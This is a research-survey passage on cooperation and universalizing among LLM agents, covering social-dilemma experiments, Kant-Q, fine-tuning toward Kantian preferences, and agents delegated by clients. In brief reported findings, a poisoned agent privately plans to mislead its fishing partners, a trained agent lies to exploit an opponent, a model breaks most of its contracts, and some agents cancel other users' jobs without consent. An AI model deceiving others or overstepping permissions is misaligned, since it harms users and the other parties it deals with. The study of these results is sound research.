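The same researchers found a similar failure with a rule that is harder to guess. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent had one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. The larger server had failed and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. In a controlled test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried the larger server in 1,152 decisions when they had only the basic rules or a reminder of them. When they were also told that the server could recover, and saw the more detailed of two versions of the status report, Luna tried it 58 per cent of the time and Haiku 99 per cent.

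Ezaki and colleagues then gave nine agents a record showing that the larger of two servers had just completed a job. With one round left, the larger server had room for six jobs and the smaller for two. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to the larger server, so about six of a possible eight jobs finished. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9 jobs.

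With all nine agents on the larger server, each has a six in nine chance of finishing its job, but an agent that moved to the smaller server would be certain to finish. So this outcome also fails the Nash standard. If the agents must all use the same probability, they do best to choose the larger server 74 per cent of the time, which finishes 7.40 jobs on average. In the corresponding Nash equilibrium, they choose it 81 per cent of the time and finish 7.29. As on the lake, an agent making a best reply ignores how its choice lowers the others' chances.

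The agents didn't know that nine jobs remained. But when the researchers told them, Haiku still chose the larger server every time, and Luna's choices didn't change on average.

### What makes copies differ

In another test, the researchers added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number, while in others each agent received a different one. Overall, both conditions used exactly the same set of prompts. The table gives the average number of jobs finished.

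| | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol chose the larger server about equally often with shared numbers (160 of 216 requests) and different ones (158). But with shared numbers, all nine agents chose it in 17 of the 24 groups, and nearly all avoided it in the other seven. An agent that chose the larger server could expect about 96 per cent of its group to have chosen it too, compared with only about 12 per cent for an agent that didn't. If the two servers had been cooperation and defection in the base game, these figures would have met the condition for cooperating, at about 2.9 against 1.5.

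This dependence is real, but it comes from the shared number. In an earlier run with different numbers, Sol never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7 and usually did when it was higher. An agent that knew this about itself could predict its copies' choices from the shared number, and its own choice would add little to that prediction. Random numbers aren't a reliable remedy, since Haiku ignored them and Luna almost did.

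*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), also by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, reports the same effect with identification codes. Groups of four agents had to decide separately whether to take part in an activity, and did best if a third of them joined. When all four shared a code, they made the same choice in 91 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Independent choices at the same rates would have produced unanimity in 19 and 22 per cent. The models tended to read the code as a number and join if it fell in the lowest third of its range. Explicitly telling them to choose at random and independently reduced unanimity only to 61 and 69 per cent.

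When Sol's four agents had identical prompts with no code, they were unanimous in 39 per cent of groups, close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. So an identical prompt gives copies the same odds of making each choice, but it doesn't correlate their choices unless it contains something the model can use as a shared source of randomness.

### What models do when told they are alike

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models cooperate because the other player is similar to them. They gave nine models the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval* and told each how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent.

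GPT-5.4 mini, the model that jammed the road, defected at every level of similarity. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o randomized throughout.

A similarity score of 70 per cent does not specify what the other player does the rest of the time. If it defects, cooperating is better in this game when the score is above 50 per cent. If it does the opposite of what the first player does, the threshold is 75 per cent. The models that switched to cooperating between 60 and 80 per cent therefore made a defensible calculation, and they mostly reasoned from their own payoffs. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of responses.

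The models were much worse at judging whether a score was evidence of anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues also computed real scores, usually from how often two models gave the same answers on existing tests. Such a score measures agreement, so two models could score high because they share habits and still fail the condition for cooperating.

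### What models say about decision theory

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models held views more favourable to evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic reported the same trend in 2026, when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes models' scores on 407 questions from this dataset that test whether a model can reason about such problems. It does not score the questions about attitudes because they have no objectively correct answers.

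More recent models have also favoured functional decision theory. In the experiment that trained Kimi on twin prisoner's dilemmas, the comparison models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred that theory 100 times out of 100. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, as a customer, broke 90 per cent of its catering contracts without provocation. The two results are compatible, because its catering partners were simple programs that didn't reason as it did. But they show that a model's stated theory is a poor guide to whether it will cooperate with a given partner.

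A model might cooperate with a copy because it cares about the copy, because the two share a goal, or because of its decision theory, so cooperation doesn't show which theory it follows either. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, suggest testing situations where these explanations predict different behaviour. If the copy's reward is opposed to the model's own, a model that cooperated only because of a shared goal should stop, while one that cares about its group should continue. To isolate the superrational motive, researchers could let a coin toss decide the copy's move and tell the model so. A model that cared enough about the copy would still cooperate, but a selfish superrational one would defect.

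## Training and prompting AI agents to universalize

Some researchers have tried to build the Kantian question into AI agents. They have used a sentence in the prompt, worked examples for the model to imitate, and a learning rule that ignores every round in which the players choose different actions.

### A sentence in the prompt

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a natural resource. In the fishing scenario, a lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the fishing ends.

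A run lasts at most 12 months. If five agents each take 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100 each time, so each agent can catch 120 tons over the year. If they each take 20 tons in the first month, they get nothing more.

Restraint can be a best reply here, unlike in the base game. Suppose the other four agents always take 10 tons. An agent that empties the lake in the first month gets 60 tons, while one that takes 10 tons for 11 months and empties the lake in the twelfth gets 170. So even a selfish agent should hold back until the last month if it trusts the others to keep taking 10 tons.

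Most models of the time did not limit their use of a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two settings with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The smaller models usually exhausted the resource in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs.

The researchers then added a one-sentence warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which is 10 tons each when the lake is full. On average, groups with this warning lasted 4 months longer, and each agent collected 29 more units.

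The sentence was meant to make the agents universalize, but it also calculated the sustainable limit for them. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without any group interaction, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time, and the models that did better on this test also sustained the resource for longer. Knowing the limit would help any agent that wanted to keep fishing, whatever standard it followed. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing a prompt that gives only the limit with one that asks only what would happen if everyone did the same.

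### Replications and newer models

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with old and new models. They also wrote a version with the same arithmetic in which housemates must clear away rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. The table shows how many months, out of 12, groups lasted on average.

| Model | Fishery | Fishery with the sentence | Rubbish, no sentence |
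|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The strongest models survived without the sentence, but it still affected how much they caught. GPT-4o's agents were so cautious without it that they averaged only 71 tons each over the year, compared with 116 when it was included. They took more even though the sentence warned against taking too much, which suggests that they were using the number in it.

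The rubbish version suggests that the weaker models failed as much because of the story as because of their principles. Llama 2 13B ruined the lake in the first month even with the sentence, but kept the house livable for a year without it. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models without giving them the sentence. A group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted all 12 months. The GPT-4o mini agent overfished in the first month, before the agents could talk, and cut back after the others objected. With two GPT-4o mini agents in the group, average survival fell to 6.3 months, and with three, the fish stock collapsed immediately. In a one-shot game, objecting after the first move would be too late to change the outcome.

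*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reports more recent runs with Qwen3-32B agents told to maximize their own long-term income from fishing. The ordinary agents lasted all 12 months in each of five runs. A selfish goal was thus enough to sustain the lake, as expected from the arithmetic when agents plan ahead and trust one another. But groups of an Olmo model of similar size with the same goal collapsed half the time.

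Kumar and colleagues then replaced one of the five Qwen agents with a copy trained on documents that described AI users as mostly exploitative. All 15 groups collapsed, after 3.7 months on average. The replacement took 23 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each, and it privately planned to mislead them. In one run it planned a catch just over the agreed limit because the excess would be easy to explain away. The other four agents' restraint did not protect the lake or their own catches.

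### Fine-tuning on worked answers

Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on new examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o. They trained one to act as homo economicus, which cares only about its own payoff, and the other to act as homo moralis with *k* = 1/2, which gives equal weight to its actual payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy.

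Each version trained on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. One player moved first and the other saw that move before replying. The model didn't know which role it would have, so it had to give a plan for moving first, for answering cooperation and for answering defection. The researchers computed the best plan for each game and wrote out the reasoning for the model to imitate. They assumed that other players would cooperate at the rates that people in an earlier experiment had expected: 33 per cent of the time as first movers, 28 per cent in answer to cooperation and 11 per cent in answer to defection.

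When asked for a plan, homo moralis universalizes the whole plan, including any conditions, by imagining both players following it. With the base game's payoffs and those beliefs, its best plan is to cooperate conditionally, by cooperating first, returning cooperation and answering defection with defection. This plan scores 2.13 by the formula, against 1.96 for always cooperating and 1.44 for always defecting.

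Lu and colleagues tested the models on six games of this kind, 50 times each. The table shows how often players cooperated, alongside results from the earlier experiment on people.

| | As first mover | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Trained as homo economicus | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained as homo moralis | 98% | 89% | 6% |

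The selfish version's behavior changed greatly as second mover. It also cooperated as first mover, which was a mistake given its own stated beliefs. The researchers suspect the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best reply.

The moral version behaved much as GPT-4o had before training, so most of these games can't show whether it had learned to universalize. A more informative game paid 45 each for mutual cooperation, 90 to a lone defector and 10 to a lone cooperator. If both players cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, each averages 50 over the two roles, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. The moral version returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time in this game but always in the other five, so it was responding to the payoffs roughly as universalizing requires.

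The model was less reliable in trust games, which weren't in its training data. In two of them, keeping the money was the right choice under its formula, because the average payoff was 50 whether everyone kept or everyone shared, and keeping brought a higher actual payoff. The model kept the money 70 per cent of the time in one and never in the other. When Lu and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to all the model's choices, they estimated *k* at 0.41, close to the target of 0.5 and well above the 0.05 for untrained GPT-4o. But their estimate for the selfish version of the model was 0.17, when it should have been zero.

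They also tried prompting alone, describing each character to GPT-4o without giving it the formula. With both descriptions, it cooperated at high rates but did not respond properly to the payoffs. GovSim's sentence may have worked better because it specified how agents should apply their principle, including the number of tons.

Lu and colleagues mention one earlier attempt, by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi in 2024, to fine-tune models towards cooperative moral behaviour in social dilemmas.

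### Driving and pricing

Training on one game is useful only if what the models learn carries over to others. Lu and colleagues first asked the models about self-driving cars that must kill either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. People tend to approve of cars that save the most lives but would rather not buy one, which makes car buying a social dilemma. The table shows willingness to buy such a car on a scale from 0 to 100.

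| | Riding with a family member | Riding with a coworker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 37 |
| GPT-4o before training | 66 | 71 |
| Trained as homo economicus | 20 | 88 |
| Trained as homo moralis | 66 | 67 |

The moral version treated family and coworkers alike, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a consistent Kantian rule. But GPT-4o answered almost the same way before fine-tuning, so there is little evidence that fine-tuning produced the rule. The selfish version's answers changed far more.

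The pricing test is a better check because the formula makes a prediction. Two sellers with equal costs set prices for 300 rounds. If each makes a best reply in a single round, both charge 1.47. If each charges the price it would like both to charge, that price is 1.93, the monopoly price. Two sellers with *k* = 1/2 should charge about 1.71 in a single round. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting the rival increases sales.

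| Both sellers | Long-run profit | Undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Trained as homo economicus | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Trained as homo moralis | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral sellers charged the least under both prompts, although the formula implies that they should charge more than selfish ones. With the second prompt, they priced below the best-reply level. Because either seller could then have raised its actual profit by charging more, and both would have earned more if they had done so together, no value of *k* justifies prices that low.

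Lu and colleagues call the low prices consistent with Kantian preferences for outcomes that could be universalized. That would make sense if universalizing included the customers, but the formula they used to train the model counts only the players. It seems more likely that the model had learned a general style of behaviour and some arithmetic for prisoner's dilemmas, and that it followed the style rather than the arithmetic in the unfamiliar setting.

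### Learning only from matching moves

Kant-Q, the algorithm designed by Bharadwaj and colleagues, doesn't depend on a model's grasp of morality. It modifies Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of how much it expects to get from each action in each situation. In Kant-Q, the entry for an action stands for what the agent expects if *everyone* takes it. Each round has four steps:

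1. The agent takes the action with the highest entry or, some of the time, a random one.
2. It observes its own payoff, the new situation and whether all players took the same action.
3. If they did, it updates the entry for that action.
4. If they didn't, it leaves the table unchanged.

The update is

new entry = (1 − *α*) × old entry + *α* × (payoff + *γ* × best entry in the new situation),

where *α* is a step size that shrinks with each update of the entry, and *γ* is the weight on the future. In the repeated base game with *γ* = 0.9, the entry for cooperating settles at 30, because 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. The entry for defecting settles at 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The 5 for a lone defector never enters the table, so the agent learns to cooperate.

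Ordinary Q-learning has difficulty when several agents learn at once, because the reward for an action depends on what the other agents do, and their behavior keeps changing. In Kant-Q, an agent updates its table only after rounds in which all players acted alike, so the others affect only how often it updates each entry. The agent is in effect solving a problem for a single player whose choice sets everyone's action. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning to prove that, in a symmetric game, all the agents' tables approach the same limit as long as the agents keep updating every entry. The highest entries in that limit give a simple Kantian equilibrium.

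If two common actions tie for best, the tables still converge, but the agents may go on choosing different ones indefinitely.

In the experiment on the repeated base game, two Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate, while two ordinary Q-learners learned to always defect. Two Friend-Q agents also learned to always defect, because Friend-Q assumes the other player will help, and the most helpful thing that player can do is cooperate while the agent defects. Kant-Q succeeded, but its result isn't evidence that learning agents discover a reason to cooperate, because Bharadwaj and colleagues put the Kantian comparison of 3 with 1 into its update rule.

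### Five and two hundred fishers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also rebuilt the GovSim fishery for learning algorithms, with eight possible catches from 0 to 50 tons and a lake whose size increases with the number of agents. After a million training steps, the agents fished for up to 12 months, starting with a full lake.

| Method | 5 agents: months | 5 agents: tons each | 200 agents: months | 200 agents: tons each |
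|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learning on the group's average catch, best setting | 12 | 113 | 5.4 | 48 |

With independent exploration, each agent decided for itself when to try a random catch, and did so half the time. Each therefore had a 1 in 16 chance of randomly picking any particular catch. The chance that five agents would all pick a particular catch that none of them currently favoured was 1 in 16⁵, or about one in a million. With 200 agents it was effectively zero. The agents almost never learned because their choices almost never matched. Independent exploration had worked in the base game because two players with two actions match often enough by accident.

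With shared exploration, the agents agree on a starting number for their random number generators before training. In each round, they all try the same random action without exchanging messages, and every round counts toward training. The training needed for a given accuracy hardly grows with the number of agents. After training, the agents stop exploring and follow their tables.

A company can easily give its own fleet a common starting number. Agents with different owners would have to agree on one, and somebody would have to tell each of them whether all the others had acted alike. If they can arrange both, they may be able to agree on a catch directly. Kant-Q is more useful when nobody knows in advance which catch is best.

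Under the Kantian rule, all agents also caught the same amount (last row of the table), because Kant-Q learns a single action for everyone. Five agents that instead learned from the group's average catch came close to the best total, but they divided it unequally and some overfished. Their training rewarded a large total however they divided it.

### Exploiters and unequal players

Bharadwaj and colleagues concede that other agents can exploit Kant-Q. An agent that has learned to cooperate with other Kant-Q agents will keep cooperating with a defector and get a payoff of 0 each round, because it has no way to detect or punish defection.

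Learning alongside a permanent defector doesn't reliably fix this. The two players' actions match only when both defect, so the Kant-Q agent never updates its entry for cooperating, and its choice depends on that entry's starting value rather than on any judgment of the other player. In the base game with *γ* = 0.9, an agent whose entries started between 0 and 1 would learn to defect, because its entry for defecting would rise towards 10. If all its entries started above 10, it would keep cooperating. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having the agent test whether the others are Kantian and switch to best replies if they aren't, but in a one-shot game it has no earlier moves on which to base the test.

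They also concede that "everyone plays the same action" has no useful meaning in an asymmetric game. GovSim avoids the problem because, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, all its agents have the same role and the same rights to the resource. If one agent fished for a village and another for a single household, it would no longer be obvious that they should universalize equal catches. Roemer's additive and multiplicative versions allow for such differences, but they assume that players can vary their effort continuously. Bharadwaj and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

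Kant-Q can't learn a conditional rule such as tit-for-tat, even in a symmetric game. If one player cooperated last round and the other defected, two tit-for-tat players will now take different actions, so Kant-Q would discard the round. Its table holds actions, whereas the plans in Lu and colleagues' training data could include conditions. Bharadwaj and colleagues regard universalizing policies rather than actions as the main open problem.

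### Training for conditional cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models to reward cooperation and punish greed. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on repeated social dilemmas played against themselves, rewarding each player for its own payoff. All the models ended up greedy, even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they had started out more cooperative.

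The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the other player's advantage multiplied by the sum of the player's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting most. This term reinforces moves that help the other player when the player has been doing well and moves that hurt the other when it has been doing badly, which results in something like tit-for-tat.

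In one of the games, two players repeatedly claimed shares of hats, books and balls that they valued differently. Cooperating meant leaving the other player what that player valued more. The table shows average payoffs per round for a Qwen model trained this way and for simple fixed strategies.

| Pairing | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model and its own kind | 110 | 110 |
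| Trained model and greedy player | 82 | 87 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy player | 68 | 142 |
| Trained model and unconditional cooperator | 134 | 103 |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Against a greedy player, the trained model did about as well as another greedy player would have, while the unconditional cooperator lost heavily. But the model also exploited unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

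Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed opponent. In a game with messages, one of these agents learned to exploit OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, sometimes by lying about which of them had the winning hand. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, new agents learned to cooperate because that earned them the most.

Training is less dependable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train an Olmo model in the game with messages broke down into malformed output. Training also requires access to the other player's payoffs, although the finished model doesn't.

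All of these games were repeated, and Advantage Alignment depends on repetition. The term it adds to ordinary training uses the sum of advantages from earlier rounds, so it is zero in the first round. A one-shot game has only one round, so Advantage Alignment reduces to the ordinary training that made the models greedy.

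## Which rule an agent should follow when it acts for someone

The agents in most of these experiments played for points that nobody would spend. An agent that negotiates a contract or books a hotel risks its principal's money. A person who cooperates in the base game and gets 0 has been generous or unlucky with their own payoff, but when an agent does the same, its principal bears the loss.

### Loyalty and its limits

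Suppose a client sends an agent to play the base game once against a stranger's agent, and nothing connects the two agents' choices. Defecting earns the client more whatever the other agent does, so an agent that cooperates gives away its client's money. Both clients would be better off if both agents cooperated, but the agent's job is to look after only its own client, and it is misaligned if that client wouldn't endorse its choice.

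The same reasoning can count against defecting. Some clients would rather take 3 than exploit a stranger for 5, and an agent that defects on their behalf fails them too. A loyal agent therefore has to find out what its client wants, which may not be the largest payoff.

Loyalty also has limits in human professions. A lawyer argues for one side but may not lie to the court. A broker selling a house doesn't have to offer the buyer a low price but may not forge the survey. Such rules restrict the means an agent may use but let the client gain as much as honest means allow.

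Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a similar rule in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests it should also weigh. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. The document compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. It also says Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, principal or not.

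These limits allow an agent to defect in the base game if the agents exchange no messages, since a silent defector deceives nobody, but they forbid it to promise cooperation while planning to defect. An honest agent gives up the chance to win 5 by deception, but it can make promises that others have reason to believe. If two such agents each promise to cooperate provided the other does, their clients get 3 each instead of 1.

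Askell and colleagues add that Claude talks with so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", in which one lie can damage trust in every later conversation. So an encounter may be one-shot for the client but not for the model. Suppose one client gets 5 instead of 3 if the model lies, but if the lie is discovered, each of *n* later clients gets 1 instead of 3. Clients as a group lose on average whenever *n* times the chance of discovery is above 1. With a million later clients, any chance above one in a million is too high. The client who would gain from the lie has little reason to care about the others, so a developer can't rely on each client's instructions to prevent such lies.

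Askell and colleagues also hold Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked it to take. They think a financial adviser who moves a client's funds into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. By that reasoning, an agent that gives away its client's money on its own initiative is more at fault than one whose client told it to be generous.

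### Choosing an agent as a game

A client choosing between agents faces a different decision from the agent's own. Suppose two clients each send an agent that always defects, one that always cooperates, or a conditional cooperator. The conditional cooperator can tell which type it faces, for instance by reading the other agent's code, and cooperates with both kinds of cooperator. The table shows the payoffs in the base game, with the row client's first.

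| | Always defects | Always cooperates | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperates | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Conditional | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

These choices have two Nash equilibria, one in which both clients send defectors and one in which both send conditional agents. Two unconditional cooperators also earn 3 each, but this is not an equilibrium because either client could get 5 by sending a defector instead. Pairing a conditional agent with an unconditional cooperator is not an equilibrium either, because the client with the conditional agent could earn more by sending a defector.

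There is a good argument for the cooperative equilibrium. Sending a conditional agent weakly dominates sending an unconditional cooperator, because it earns 1 instead of 0 against a defector and the same otherwise. If each client knows that the other will therefore rule out the unconditional cooperator, only the conditional agent and the defector remain. The conditional agent then weakly dominates the defector, because it earns 3 instead of 1 against another conditional agent and the same against a defector. Both clients end up with 3 after only two steps of deletion, whereas in the traveler's dilemma this kind of deletion led both players to the worst price.

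A client who doubts that the other will reason this way can use a simpler test. A conditional agent earns 2 more than a defector would against another conditional agent, 2 less against an unconditional cooperator, and the same against a defector. The conditional agent is therefore the better choice whenever the other client is more likely to send a conditional agent than an unconditional cooperator.

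A client with an agent like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would not need even this estimate, because the agent earns at least as much as a defector against every type. But it does so by defecting against unconditional cooperators, which leaves the people who sent them worse off.

The cooperative equilibrium depends on conditional agents recognizing defectors. If a defector can fool a conditional agent more than half the time, a client who sends a defector against one earns more than 3 on average, and the equilibrium disappears. If the agents can't learn anything about each other, the clients face the same choice as in the base game.

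### An experiment on delegation

People who delegate may make different choices from people who play for themselves. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) tested this in a game in which a group contributes to a common fund over ten rounds to avert a likely disaster. If the total reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that they lose everything. In one experiment people chose agents to play for them, in another they programmed the agents, and a third mixed people and agents. As the title indicates, delegation promoted cooperation.

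This game is more favourable to cooperation than the base game. If six players with 40 units each contribute 20, they reach the target and each keep 20. A player who gives nothing while the other five give 20 each makes the group miss the target, and can then expect to keep only 4 (10 per cent of 40). Contributing is therefore a best reply if the others do their share. But no player can reach the target alone, so everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium.

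The players' main problem is whether they can count on each other. Choosing an agent in advance may help, because an agent with a fixed plan won't abandon it halfway through. But people might not choose cooperative agents for a game where defecting always pays more. Letting people program their own agents is a good way to find out what they want done with their money, which an agent has to know to serve them loyally.

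### When one developer supplies both agents

The two clients may well get their agents from the same developer. Suppose the developer trains a single rule into the model and clients can't change it. Both agents then make the same choice, so neither client can get 5 or 0. Each gets 1 if the rule is to defect and 3 if it is to cooperate.

Unlike a Kantian player, this developer doesn't have to imagine that everyone will make the same choice, because both agents will do whatever it chooses. It also doesn't need the superrational argument, because its choice causes the behaviour of both agents. Even a strict causal theorist who wanted to serve the clients would therefore train the model to cooperate.

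The case is weaker when the agents also meet other developers' agents. Suppose the developer supplies a share *m* of all agents. Agents meet at random and can't tell whom they face, and the other developers' agents cooperate with probability *p*. If the developer trains its agents to cooperate instead of defecting, its clients' average payoff changes by

2*m* − (1 − *m*)(1 + *p*).

The clients gain 2 when two of the developer's agents meet and lose 1 + *p* when one of them meets an outsider. This is the functional reasoner's formula from earlier, but with the developer's market share replacing the guess about whether the other player uses the same algorithm. The threshold therefore again lies between one third and one half.

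With several developers of equal size, the average payoffs to one developer's clients are as follows.

| Number of developers | It cooperates, others cooperate | It defects, others cooperate | It cooperates, others defect | It defects, others defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

Two developers have no dilemma, since cooperating never leaves their clients worse off. With three, defecting weakly dominates, and with four or more it strictly dominates. Competing developers who each look after their own clients would therefore all train their agents to defect, and every client would get 1 instead of 3.

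A developer could respond by training its agents to cooperate only with their own copies, if the agents can recognize them. Its clients would average 1 + 2*m* when everyone else defects, which is more than 1 however small the developer is. But the rule favours larger developers. Clients of a developer with 60 per cent of the market would average 2.2, and those of one with 10 per cent would average 1.2, even if the two models were equally good. Clients would have a reason to move to the largest developer, which would widen the gap.

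Developers could avoid this by agreeing on a way for their conditional agents to recognize one another. Every client would then get 3. The largest developer would gain the least, since its clients' agents already mostly meet copies of themselves, and it would lose its advantage over smaller rivals.

Clients' instructions can undo any of these arrangements. If each client may tell the model to maximize that client's payoff, and the model obeys by defecting, choosing an instruction is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that wants its clients to get 3 has to keep them from switching the rule off. The model is then less obedient to each client, but all the clients are better off. Askell and colleagues already take this approach with Claude, letting the businesses and people who use it adjust many defaults while keeping some limits fixed.

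Agents that follow the same policy can still act differently. In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, nine of 24 groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents finished every possible job when each agent had its own random number, and none did when the whole group shared one. A developer choosing a policy for every copy should therefore ask which rule it would want them all to follow, and for some problems that rule needs a way to make the copies act differently.

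### One agent for everyone

Users who share a resource could also let one agent act for all of them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with giving each user a separate agent. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five recent models in each. The users had different goals and couldn't all get what they wanted.

In the first setting, researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. In the second, programmers needed fixes merged into shared software before a deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, and urgent patients could get an appointment only if a routine patient moved. The table compares the single agent with separate agents that could send one another messages. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient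 got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5: separate agents | Claude Opus 5: one agent | Claude Sonnet 5: separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software deadline | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

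Separate agents seem to do badly mostly because they coordinate poorly, rather than because each fights for its own user. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 to 10 per cent as groups grew from four to sixteen. When ordering meals and trips, agents often confirmed the order before they had seen a message about the request. Somebody had sent the confirming agent the request in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but the agent had seen it before confirming in only 47 to 67 per cent.

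Fairly simple remedies also helped, which suggests that loyalty was not the main obstacle. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of runs with the rule, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without it. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, along with advice on following through, raised the separate Opus 5 agents' result to 95 per cent, above the single agent's.

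In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Anyone who judges agents only by the group's result would therefore have to prefer the ones that interfered, although few users would want a stranger's agent to cancel their work.

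The experiment compares everyone using a separate agent with everyone sharing one, which is the comparison a Kantian would make. It doesn't show what would happen if a single user left the shared agent and sent a private one to claim more of the budget. If that user gained by leaving, others would do the same, and choosing to share an agent would be another social dilemma. An employer can require its staff to share an agent, but somebody would have to give strangers booking through the same website an incentive to share one.

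### Policies and single choices

Anthropic's guidance for Claude includes reasoning close to the developer's. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people send it similar messages. They suggest imagining 1,000 users who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. Most are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should tell them. It should refuse a more dangerous request even if only one in a million users would misuse the answer.

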